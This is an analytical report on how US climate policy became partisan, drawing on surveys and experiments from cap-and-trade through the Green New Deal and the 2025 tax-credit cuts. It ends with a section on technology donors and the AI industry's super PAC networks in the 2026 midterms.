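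The order of events is much less clear for the few Republicans who had supported a cap. Their numbers in the Senate were still growing in June 2008, which is hard to reconcile with Skocpol's view that conservative pressure had ruled out compromise by 2007. The pledge appeared a month later, and within a year Republican belief in climate change had dropped, party leaders had decided to oppose Obama, and the Tea Party had formed. These events happened too close together to separate the causes by date.

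Some Republicans who appeared to reverse themselves may never have intended to vote for a cap that would take effect. Twelve Republican senators backed a non-binding resolution in 2005, and nine were on record for ending debate in 2008, when a law was out of reach. None backed a bill in 2010, when a Democratic president was ready to sign one.

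## Taxes, regulation and the Green New Deal, 2014 to 2026

Many of the Republicans who ran against cap-and-trade in 2010 attacked it as a tax and disputed the science. The two positions are logically separate, because a tax can be a bad idea whether or not people are warming the planet. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that opposition to the policy helps cause doubt about the science. *Solution aversion* means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) called the term a new name for an old phenomenon in climate politics.

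### Beliefs that changed with the remedy

In a climate experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University's business school, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a proposed remedy, which was either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology.

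Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants saw the same forecast of rising temperatures but read about different remedies. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Among Democrats, the remedy made no difference to belief in the forecast.

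Similarly, liberals in an experiment on violent home break-ins expressed much more concern about intruders when told that gun control would reduce such violence than when told it would increase it (Bangor Daily News, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, 2014). Campbell and Kay concluded that people of any ideology tend to deny facts that threaten it.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, and the researchers called for larger samples. If half the participants in the climate experiment were Republicans, roughly 30 to 47 Republicans read about each remedy, and the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 19 to 23 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than 33 points.

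In later experiments on a related idea, researchers asked people to make a real decision about donating money to fight climate change, which gave them a selfish reason to doubt the problem. Across five treatments, the researchers found no strong role for *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning towards the conclusion one wants. This result and Campbell and Kay's could both be right, because donors dislike losing money, while the Republicans Campbell and Kay studied disliked government regulation.

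Surveys can't settle whether belief in climate change leads to support for climate policy or the reverse, because the two go together either way. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for cap-and-trade or a carbon tax among Democrats, independents and Republicans, but they acknowledged that opposition to the policies might be reducing belief.

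Campbell and Kay's climate result has another possible explanation. By 2014 Republicans knew that Democrats wanted a carbon tax, so mentioning one may have made the whole text look like a Democratic message. The experiment cannot separate dislike of taxes from distrust of the people who propose them.

### When disliking the remedy is reasonable

Conservatives can reply that someone can oppose a costly remedy without being wrong about the science. People in both parties and in other countries dislike paying for climate policy. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) describe experiments by Bechtel and Scheve in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which raising the cost of a climate agreement from 1% to 2% of national income cut support by 20 percentage points. Someone may also accept every IPCC forecast and still think that a government able to limit energy use has too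 much power.

It is even reasonable to ask for better evidence when a remedy is expensive or risky. A patient may want a second opinion before an operation but not before taking a pill. But the danger of the operation is no evidence that his tumour is small. Campbell and Kay asked participants about temperatures, and the proposed remedy told them nothing about how much temperatures would rise. So the reply is a good defence of a Republican who accepts the forecast and rejects the tax, but not of one whose forecast depends on whether the remedy is a tax.

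Some participants may have rejected the forecast only to show that they opposed the remedy. McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, notes that researchers have documented such "expressive responding" mainly on factual questions. If it explains part of the result, solution aversion affects what people tell researchers more than what they believe, though politicians who read the polls would see the same numbers either way.

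### A resolution about more than emissions

In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Senator Edward Markey, both Democrats, introduced a resolution calling for a Green New Deal. Markey had co-written the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. They took the name from Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the federal programs of the 1930s. The resolution was not binding and set out goals rather than detailed policies.

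The Green New Deal's climate goals included net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, more renewable energy, more efficient buildings and better public transport. It combined them with guaranteed jobs at a living wage, stronger rights for unions, health care, affordable housing and funding for higher education. It also named 12 groups that deserved priority, including indigenous peoples, low-income workers and "depopulated rural communities".

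Supporters of combining these goals, a strategy known as *bundling*, had learned from the defeat of cap-and-trade. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) explain that earlier campaigns had tried to build a bipartisan coalition of leaders. Bundling was meant to mobilize the public instead, including people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. It could also compensate households for higher energy prices, which had caused a backlash against carbon pricing in France, Australia and Canada.

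The argument against bundling climate policy with other policies is that each addition gives some people a new reason to oppose the package. Bergquist and her colleagues acknowledged that the strategy might alienate centrists and conservatives. Bundling also strengthened an old suspicion that Democrats were using climate change as a pretext for other goals, since universal health care is not a way to reduce emissions.

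In March 2019 the Senate's Republican leaders called a vote on the Green New Deal resolution. They evidently thought it would hurt Democrats and wanted them on record. The resolution failed 0–57, and 43 members of the Democratic caucus voted "present" rather than risk taking a position.

### Four months in which Republicans changed their minds

A few months earlier, the idea had been popular in both parties. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys of voters from December 2018 and April 2019. In the first survey, about 82% had never heard the name, but 81% of registered voters supported the proposal after reading a description, including 57% of conservative Republicans. Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal* puts support among all Republican voters at 64%.

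By April, 59% of registered voters had heard of the Green New Deal. Support remained high among Democrats but had fallen sharply among Republicans. Among people who watched Fox News more than once a week, it had dropped from 54% to 22%. *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019), a report on the same surveys, found that opposition was especially strong among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about the plan.

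Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports that support for the plan fell far more among Republicans who regularly watched Fox than among those who did not. But regular viewers may also have heard more from Republican politicians or disliked the plan more once they understood it, so the surveys cannot show how much of the decline Fox caused.

Voters also had new information by April, because sponsors had published the resolution between the two surveys. A Republican who had liked a short description of clean energy and jobs could now object to the resolution's goals for health care or guaranteed work. Other voters were reacting to things that were not in it, such as a ban on hamburgers. The drop in support therefore reflects an unknown mix of party cues, real disagreement and false claims.

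### What people chose in the experiments

In June and July 2019, just after Republican support had collapsed, Bergquist and her colleagues tested bundles on 2,476 Americans. In this *conjoint experiment*, each participant saw three pairs of bundles and picked one from each pair. A computer assembled each bundle at random from a list of social programs, economic programs, versions of a carbon tax, costs and party sponsors.

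Because the features of each package were assigned at random, the researchers could measure each feature's effect. They found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a package with a job guarantee than one with no economic program. For example, people might pick 56% of the packages with a job guarantee and 44% of those with no economic program.

| Feature of the package | Effect on how often people chose it (points) | Among Republicans |
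|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear loss |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear loss |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear loss |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Loss |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Loss |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month, not $10 | −12 | Similar to Democrats |
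| Household energy costs up $55 a month, not $10 | −21 | Similar to Democrats |

On these figures, a job guarantee would add just enough support to offset the support lost to an extra $25 a month in energy costs. Including a carbon tax slightly increased support overall but had no clear effect on Republicans. Returning the money to taxpayers did not make the tax more attractive to Republicans, although advocates of a revenue-neutral tax, such as Bob Inglis, had hoped it would.

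In a second experiment with the same participants, proposing to close coal plants by 2030 raised support by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans. Eliminating petrol cars was unpopular in both parties. A rule requiring clean electricity gained support among Republicans only if it also allowed *carbon capture*, trapping a plant's carbon dioxide and storing it underground.

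These results seem to contradict the collapse that Gustafson and colleagues observed. One explanation is that a bundle is popular until voters associate it with a party. McConnell's experiment supports this explanation. In early 2021 she asked 1,203 residents of the rural West about a policy that would cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. Some participants read only that description, while others also read that the policy was the Green New Deal.

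The name lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Republicans' average fell from 3.2 to 2.4, while Democrats' fell from 6.2 to 6.0, a change that could be due to chance. Reminding people that the region faced drought, wildfires and heat waves did not measurably change the name's effect. Fewer than 1% of the people McConnell tried to contact responded, so the averages may not represent the whole region, but random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair.

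Democrats' and Republicans' average scores were 3.0 points apart without the Green New Deal name and 3.6 points apart with it, so the name accounted for about a sixth of the final gap. Some participants may have guessed that the unnamed policy was a Democratic one, in which case party cues accounted for more of the gap. Still, Republicans' average was below the neutral score of 4 even without the name.

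The packages that Bergquist and her colleagues tested also carried some party labels. Each one listed its sponsors, and Republicans preferred packages with sponsors from both parties to packages sponsored only by Democrats. But participants never saw the name "Green New Deal", and any program could appear with any sponsor, whereas in real politics a job guarantee usually has a Democratic sponsor.

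Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, removed explicit party labels and found that bundling climate policies with other things did not increase support. In 2021 they asked 2,521 adults to rate four climate policies from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Some saw the policies alone, and others saw each one paired with something else.

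| Climate policies presented | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With social justice measures | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| With a pause in new environmental regulations | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Social justice measures, such as reserving contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities, reduced conservatives' support for the package without increasing liberals' support. Pausing regulations halved the gap in support between the two groups, but only because liberals liked the package less. Economic redistribution, which included a public health insurance option and unionized clean energy jobs, didn't change either group's support.

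The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. People in a conjoint experiment must pick one of two packages even if they dislike both, so a job guarantee can lead them to choose a climate package they still dislike. Marshall and her colleagues let people oppose everything. They also recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. In the earlier experiment, Democrats made about 1.6 times as many choices as Republicans, so their preferences had more weight in the overall figures.

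Together, the experiments suggest that economic programs can make a climate plan more attractive to people who might support one anyway, and may not drive many Republicans away. The experiments show little sign that these programs win Republicans over. Adding the programs may be enough for a party that needs only its own votes, but it will not narrow the partisan gap.

### Subsidies instead of a tax

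In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Democrats combined climate provisions with cheaper prescription drugs and subsidies for health insurance. The act offered tax credits worth hundreds of billions of dollars for wind and solar power, batteries, nuclear plants, electric cars and home improvements, rather than putting a price on carbon dioxide as the old cap-and-trade bills would have. Companies received larger credits if they paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices, and projects could earn more in places that had depended on fossil fuels.

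If Republicans had objected mainly to energy taxes and regulation, from the BTU tax of 1993 to cap-and-trade, some of them might have accepted the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. None voted for it in either chamber. But the vote was not a clean test of solution aversion, because Democrats paid for the act partly with a new minimum tax on large corporations. Some Republican senators did support another climate measure six weeks later, when they voted for the treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons.

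The act's supporters also hoped that its benefits would create defenders in both parties. Factories and solar farms need cheap land and quick permits, and Republican districts often have both. By most counts, these districts received about three-quarters or more of the clean energy investment that companies announced after the act passed. The projects' owners and workers then had a reason to lobby Republicans to keep the credits.

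In August 2024, 18 House Republicans led by Andrew Garbarino of New York wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to oppose a full repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act. They warned that ending its energy tax credits early would undermine projects that companies had already started. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a similar letter.

That summer their party put cuts to the credits into its main budget bill, which also extended the tax cuts from Donald Trump's first term and reduced spending on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The House passed the final version 218–214 on July 3, 2025. Only two Republicans voted no, so at least 19 of the 21 signers voted yes. If two more Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed on a tie.

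The signers could therefore have stopped the bill but chose not to. Their letters may still have been sincere, because voting no would also have meant letting the tax cuts expire and defying Trump, who threatened to support primary challengers against Republicans who opposed the bill. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had also asked his party to protect the credits, did vote against it, mainly because of its Medicaid cuts, but only after announcing that he would not run again.

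Lobbying for the credits may have softened the law. The House's first version would have denied them to most wind and solar farms that did not begin construction within 60 days of enactment. The final version gave developers a year to begin, until July 4, 2026, and required projects started later to be running by the end of 2027. The credits for electric cars ended in September 2025, and those for rooftop solar panels and home efficiency ended that December.

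The repeal was only partial. Nuclear power, geothermal power, large batteries and carbon capture kept credits into the 2030s, with new restrictions on Chinese parts and investment. Congress also extended a credit for biofuels, which farm states wanted. The kind of technology seems to have mattered more than where the money went, since wind and solar farms lost their credits sooner even though many were in Republican districts. The Republicans in Bergquist's experiment had also liked clean electricity better when the rules allowed carbon capture.

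Trump reversed much of the rest of federal climate policy without new legislation. The country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 successor to Kyoto, took effect in January 2026. That month he ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate treaty that George H. W. Bush had signed. In February the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. States and environmental groups sued to restore the finding.

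A future president could try to rejoin the treaties and restore the finding, but only Congress can bring back the credits. Companies that built projects using the credits can still lobby for their return, and they have more money at stake than the advocates of cap-and-trade had in 2009. They will need Republicans who care enough about the credits to vote against a bill their party's leaders want.

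## Which explanations the evidence supports

In 2025 nearly all House Republicans voted to cut tax credits that were bringing factories and solar farms to many of their districts, so local economic interests cannot fully explain the party's position on climate change. No other proposed cause fully explains it either. The timing of each cause helps show which are more plausible, as do comparisons with other countries and other American issues.

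### Before and after the parties split

*The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) cites a 1989 Gallup poll in which 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. The gap was 27 points in 2001, 42 in 2010 and 44 in 2016. The parties had clearly begun to separate before Gore's film, the Tea Party or the Green New Deal, so these may have widened the split but can't have started it.

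Legislators began to divide by party even earlier. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* used League of Conservation Voters scores from 1969 to 2016 and found that party had mattered increasingly since the late 1970s. Climate change reached national politics a decade later, so causes specific to climate cannot explain all of the division in Congress.

Industry groups organized in 1989, early enough to help start the split. Conservative think tanks joined more slowly. AI Impacts dates the first sceptical publication from a major conservative think tank to 1991 and finds that such publications became common only in 1996 and 1997, after Republicans had won Congress. The think tanks may have persuaded Republican politicians, or may have supplied arguments to politicians who had already made up their minds.

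The partisan gap kept growing after some of its likely causes had faded. The Global Climate Coalition closed in 2001, and AI Impacts writes that the mainstream media stopped presenting both sides of the scientific debate in 2003 and 2004. According to the Breakthrough Institute's essay, the share of climate stories that stressed uncertainty fell from nearly 45% during the Kyoto debate to about 10% in 2014. Industry's early campaign therefore explains the start of the gap better than its later growth, unless groups such as Americans for Prosperity continued it inside the Republican Party.

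### Conservatives in other countries

Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories in spring 2016. They asked about the causes of climate change and measured political ideology in several ways. In about three-quarters of the comparisons, conservatism and related attitudes did not predict doubt that humans are causing it.

The link between placing oneself on the political right and doubting human-caused climate change was strongest in the United States. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in doubt associated with political position.

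| Country | Correlation | Share of differences in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 19% |
| Australia | 0.30 | 9% |
| Canada | 0.16 | 3% |
| Britain | 0.08 | under 1% |

The researchers kept only about 160 people per country after dropping those who failed an attention check, so each correlation could be off by about 0.15. The correlations also changed when people placed themselves between "liberal" and "conservative" instead. Canada's rose to 0.28, and Australia's fell to 0.10, perhaps because its main conservative party is called the Liberal Party.

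The link between right-wing politics and doubt about climate change tended to be stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. The researchers used emissions as a rough measure of a country's dependence on fossil fuels, and suggested that industries and consumers with more to lose have more reason to spread or accept doubt. A comparison of 25 countries cannot establish the cause, particularly when the United States is near the top in both emissions per person and the strength of the link.

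The history of Britain, Australia and Canada fits this pattern fairly well. The British Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with almost no votes against. The act required a cut in emissions of 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. The Conservatives, then in opposition, had pressed for such a law, and in 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero. In Australia, a major coal exporter, the centre-right Liberal Party removed its leader in 2009 after he backed emissions trading. A Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and the Liberals and their allies repealed it two years later. Canada has a large oil industry, centred on Alberta. Its Conservative government announced in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and the party later campaigned against the Canadian Liberals' carbon tax.

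But Britain also produced oil and gas, and the agreement between its parties did not last. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Britain's fossil fuel industry had shrunk by then, and the country's last coal power station had closed a year earlier. The Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that wanted to abandon the net zero target. A large fossil fuel industry may make an early split more likely, but parties can evidently divide even while the industry is shrinking.

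Fierce party conflict does not always produce a split over climate change either. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* uses a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to reduce warming. Left and right did not differ significantly in seven countries, including France and South Korea, where party conflict is intense. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. General party conflict did not correlate with the gap over climate change across the 14 countries with data on both. However, a sample of 14 countries can reveal only a strong relationship, and the survey question measured willingness to change habits rather than support for policies such as a tax.

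### Climate change and other American issues

The environment is unusually partisan even by American standards. AI Impacts cites a 2023 survey in which Pew asked which of 21 policies should be a top priority. The partisan gap was 47 points for protecting the environment and 46 for dealing with climate change, about ten points more than for the next most divisive policy. General polarization cannot easily explain the extra ten points, but it could explain much of the rest, since other issues reached gaps of up to about 36 points without a figure like Al Gore or an industry group like the Global Climate Coalition.

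Belief in small government was also not enough to divide voters. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, Democrats in the late 1970s were about ten points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. According to AI Impacts, this gap closed by the end of the 1980s, after Ronald Reagan's eight years as president, and reopened in the 1990s. The Society Pages, a sociology site, says the survey has always shown a gap, so it may only have narrowed. Either way, Republican support for environmental spending grew while the party was committing itself to smaller government, and both parties voted for limits on CFCs and sulfur.

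Public disagreement between experts was not enough to make an issue partisan either. According to the Breakthrough Institute, contrarian experts appeared in about 40% of the stories on genetically modified food that quoted an expert, compared with 17% of those on climate change, yet genetically modified food never became a comparably partisan issue.

### What moved public concern

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tested several explanations for why public concern rose and fell from 2002 to 2010. They measured concern with a quarterly index based on 74 surveys. They used regression, a method that estimates how closely an outcome follows each of several factors when the others are held constant. To measure elite cues, they counted press releases and hearings in Congress and used members' votes on climate bills.

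The index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat, according to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012). It stood between 41 and 45 until 2005, peaked at about 53 in 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. Elite cues affected it most. The economy and media coverage also had an effect, though media coverage mostly followed what politicians and advocates were saying. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little. Brulle and Jenkins's summary, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), adds that *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern strongly but briefly.

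According to State of the Planet (2012), the analysis explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern. That close fit may be partly luck, because the regression had many factors and only 36 data points, one for each quarter over nine years. Brulle and his colleagues also acknowledge in a note that every factor lost statistical significance when they added the previous quarter's concern to the model. They give technical reasons for leaving it out, but the result is still fragile. The votes and press releases also came from the same quarters as the polls, so politicians may have been responding to voters.

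Two of the three researchers later extended the series to 2013 and used a different method. They again found that elite cues and the economy mattered, but this time extreme weather did too. They warned that 52 quarters were probably too few for a model with so many factors.

Carmichael and colleagues built separate indexes of concern about climate change for Democrats and Republicans from 2001 to 2014, because a national index cannot show why the parties moved apart. Coverage in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal accounted for 54% of the quarterly changes in Democrats' concern but only 1% of the changes in Republicans' concern. When Rush Limbaugh talked more about climate change, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats became more concerned. The amount of Fox coverage had no detectable effect on either party. But the study left out politicians' statements, so the apparent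 effect of newspapers could be the effect of the politicians they quoted.

Republicans' concern was most closely tied to unemployment, which supports the idea that the recession contributed to the sudden drop in 2008 and 2009. The recession does not explain why the gap lasted, because unemployment fell by about half between 2009 and 2016 while the gap grew slightly. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (2017) also found that economic risk made people in both parties more likely to deny human-caused climate change, which would lower overall belief more than it would widen the gap.

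Close elections offer better evidence that leaders influence voters. When a candidate for governor wins very narrowly, the winner's party is almost random, so states that barely elected a Republican should otherwise resemble states that barely elected a Democrat. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared such states and found that electing a Republican significantly reduced belief in global warming. Unlike the quarterly indexes, this comparison largely rules out voters' existing beliefs as the explanation. It does not show whether people were responding to the governor's words, new policies or news coverage.

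### Was the split avoidable?

Jeffrey Heninger's report for AI Impacts, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, attributes the split to alliances between environmentalists and Democrats and between fossil fuel companies and conservatives. He considers the companies more to blame but focuses on what environmentalists could have done differently.

He argues that the split was avoidable mainly by ruling out other explanations. The environment divides Americans more than other issues do, more than it divides people abroad, and more than it did in the 1980s, so he infers that broad structural causes cannot be responsible. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* objects that such an argument depends on how complete its list of alternatives is, and notes that his list omits growing Republican distrust of scientists and universities.

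Heninger's comparison with other countries is also limited because it counts only against causes that all the countries share. The United States has other conditions that no environmentalist chose, such as a two-party system and large coal and oil regions. Heninger shows persuasively that partisanship and a belief in small government do not always produce a split over the environment, but not that a few different alliances would have prevented one in the United States.

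The structural view is that the parties were separating on nearly everything and climate change would have followed. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, add that the issue was especially prone to partisan division. Republican voters are more likely to live and work in places that depend on carbon-intensive industries, and the proposed remedies involved taxes and regulation, over which Americans already disagreed. This explains well why Republicans became the party opposed to climate action, but it explains the timing less well, because those remedies were just as unwelcome to conservatives in 1990, when Democrats still held many seats in coal and oil regions.

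The two views predict different things for a new issue. If Heninger is right, the issue can stay bipartisan as long as its advocates keep influential allies in both parties and avoid losing a major fight over a badly designed bill. If the structural view is right, the parties will divide once the issue becomes prominent and someone proposes a costly remedy, and careful advocates can only delay the split. It would count against the structural view if a prominent issue with costly remedies stayed bipartisan for a decade, and against Heninger's if the parties split quickly even though the issue had influential allies in both.

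The climate record supports a mixture of explanations. By the 2000s, the parties had moved so far apart overall that some partisan gap on climate was very likely. Particular alliances and failed bills probably affected when the gap opened and how wide it became. Such events would matter most early on, before voters know which side their party is on.

### How strong the evidence is for each driver

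The ratings below show the strength of the evidence that each driver affected the partisan gap, not the size of its effect. Background sorting may have mattered more than anything else in the table, but nobody can observe the same country without it. The effects also overlap. For example, industry money helped think tanks supply arguments that politicians and broadcasters then repeated.

| Driver | Evidence that it affected the gap | Started or widened the split? |
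|---|---|---|
| Messengers | Strong for party leaders in general, from experiments and close elections. Weak for how much Gore himself mattered. | Probably helped start it among voters in the 1990s, and later widened it |
| Partisan media | Fairly strong for Fox, from the studies of channel numbers, though the direct effect seems modest. Weak for talk radio. | Fox mainly widened it. Radio may have helped start it |
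| Costs of the remedy | Moderate. Costs clearly reduce support for policies, but the experiment on belief was small. | Helped start it among politicians, then widened it |
| Regional interests | Moderate. They help predict votes in Congress and fit the pattern across countries. | At first divided both parties internally. Widened the split as Republicans won coal and oil seats |
| Background sorting | Moderate. It began in Congress before climate change was an issue, but its effect is hard to isolate. | Made a split more likely, then widened it |
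| Industry alignment | Moderate for blocking laws, weak for dividing the parties. | Probably helped start it. Its later role is unclear |

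## The technology industry's party ties, 2016 to 2026

The oil industry already gave most of its donations to Republicans in 1990, before climate change divided the parties. Technology workers favored Democrats even more strongly than the oil industry had favored Republicans. Business Insider cites an analysis by the data firm GovPredict, which found that employees of the biggest technology companies gave about $40 million to political causes over the 14 years from 2004, more than 90% of it to Democrats. By 2026 some of the industry's richest owners were among the Republican Party's largest donors, but most of their employees had not joined them in supporting the party.

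### Owners and employees

Each party's share of the technology industry's donations depends on whose money researchers count. The Markup (2020) and Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (2022) counted employees' donations. OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups* covers the whole communications and electronics sector, which includes film and television as well as computing. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) added up donations from billionaires who made their fortunes in technology or finance.

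| Cycle | Who gave | Where the money went | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Employees of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon | 88%, 84%, 77% and 77% to Democrats | The Markup |
| 2020 | Technology and finance billionaires | $186 million more to Democrats | The Washington Post |
| 2022 | Employees of the same four companies | 15% to conservatives | Pardes and Burke |
| 2024 | Communications and electronics sector | 79% to Democrats, 20% to Republicans | OpenSecrets |
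| 2024 | Technology and finance billionaires | $509 million more to Republicans | The Washington Post |

Technology employees moved only slightly to the right. Pardes and Burke found that the conservative share of donations was larger in 2022 than in the two previous cycles, but still small. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal finding that about 80% of donations at companies such as Google and Microsoft went to Democrats in the 2024 cycle. Companies' own political action committees matter less here because most of the industry's money in 2020 came from individuals. The sector gave more than $87 million in the 2020 cycle, over twice its 2016 total.

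Silicon Valley's voters also remained mostly Democratic. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, moved 8 points towards Donald Trump in 2024 but still chose Kamala Harris by 68% to 28%. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) quotes a former mayor of Mountain View who said the shift to the right involved "a handful of people who've gotten the attention".

That handful gave very large sums. Billionaires in technology and finance went from giving Democrats $186 million more than Republicans to giving Republicans $509 million more than Democrats, a swing of $695 million in four years. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave $294 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. If the $509 million includes his gifts, the other billionaires still gave Republicans $215 million more than they gave Democrats. The figures combine technology with finance, so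 they don't show how much of the swing came from technology.

The OpenSecrets share omits most of this. It excludes the $162 million that the sector's donors gave to outside groups, mainly super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Even if all of that had gone to Republicans, Democrats would have received just over half of the sector's money. But Musk alone gave Republicans more than the roughly $262 million that the whole sector gave to Democratic candidates and parties. OpenSecrets must have counted much of his money under another industry, because the sector's Republican donations and outside money total less than $294 million.

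### Why some owners backed Trump

Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, the day a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania. Three days later Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explained on their podcast why they supported Trump too. They said Joe Biden's policies were hurting start-ups, which their firm invests in.

One complaint was that Biden's antitrust regulators had challenged more purchases of start-ups by large companies, which are often how investors make their money. This was a weak reason to prefer Trump, whose first administration had brought major antitrust cases against Google and Facebook. Cryptocurrency policy was a stronger reason. Biden's financial regulators had sued several crypto companies, Andreessen Horowitz had invested billions in crypto, and Trump promised friendlier treatment.

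Andreessen and Horowitz also objected to Biden's proposed tax on *unrealized gains*, meaning increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. The proposal set a minimum tax of 25% on the income of people worth over $100 million and counted these gains as income. A founder whose shares rose by $100 million on paper could owe up to $25 million without receiving any cash. The plan would have let people whose wealth was hard to sell postpone much of the tax, for a charge, so it threatened founders less than its critics suggested, but it could still have cost rich investors a lot.

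On AI, Andreessen and Horowitz objected to Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The reporting threshold was too high to affect ordinary start-ups, but the two men feared that more rules would follow. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Musk's case shows that these choices had little to do with AI risk. He complained mostly about immigration, free speech and government regulation in general. Six weeks after endorsing Trump, he said that California should probably pass an AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed. The Post attributes the wider shift to technology billionaires rebelling against the Biden administration's criticism and policing of their industry. Republicans courted them by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. Mark Cuban,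 a billionaire who supported Harris, told the Post that Democrats had turned their backs on successful business people and "it backfired".

These explanations all involve money, so they do not suggest a lasting attachment to the Republican Party. Some Republicans doubted the new donors for that reason. After several technology leaders dined at the White House, Stephen Bannon, a former Trump adviser, warned that they were "all in for themselves" and would change sides when Republicans stumbled.

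### Two networks of AI money

In August 2025, donors from the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Its biggest named donors are Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. OpenAI is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. A rival network, Public First, appeared some months later with support from Anthropic, another frontier developer.

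The networks disagree about who should write the rules and how strict they should be. The industry groups' main demand is one national framework that overrides state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The groups argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. Public First wants binding safeguards for frontier developers. The table below draws on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

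| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other staff |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Leaders | One strategist from each party | One former member of Congress from each party |

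Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. This kind of group raises a large reserve, spends it against a few candidates who want regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. If the strategy works, other politicians avoid the subject even though the group spends nothing on them.

Anthropic made its gift on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition limits what Anthropic paid for directly, but money for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

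Published totals for the networks' spending differ by tens of millions of dollars. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives an early count. Two trackers give later counts. Gage uses the one from the newsletter Transformer, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the one by the writer Molly White. NDTV Profit republished Bloomberg's figures.

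| Whose count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC | Both networks, to the end of June 2026 | At least $44 million |
| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Transformer | AI-focused super PACs, to November 6 | $72.3 million |
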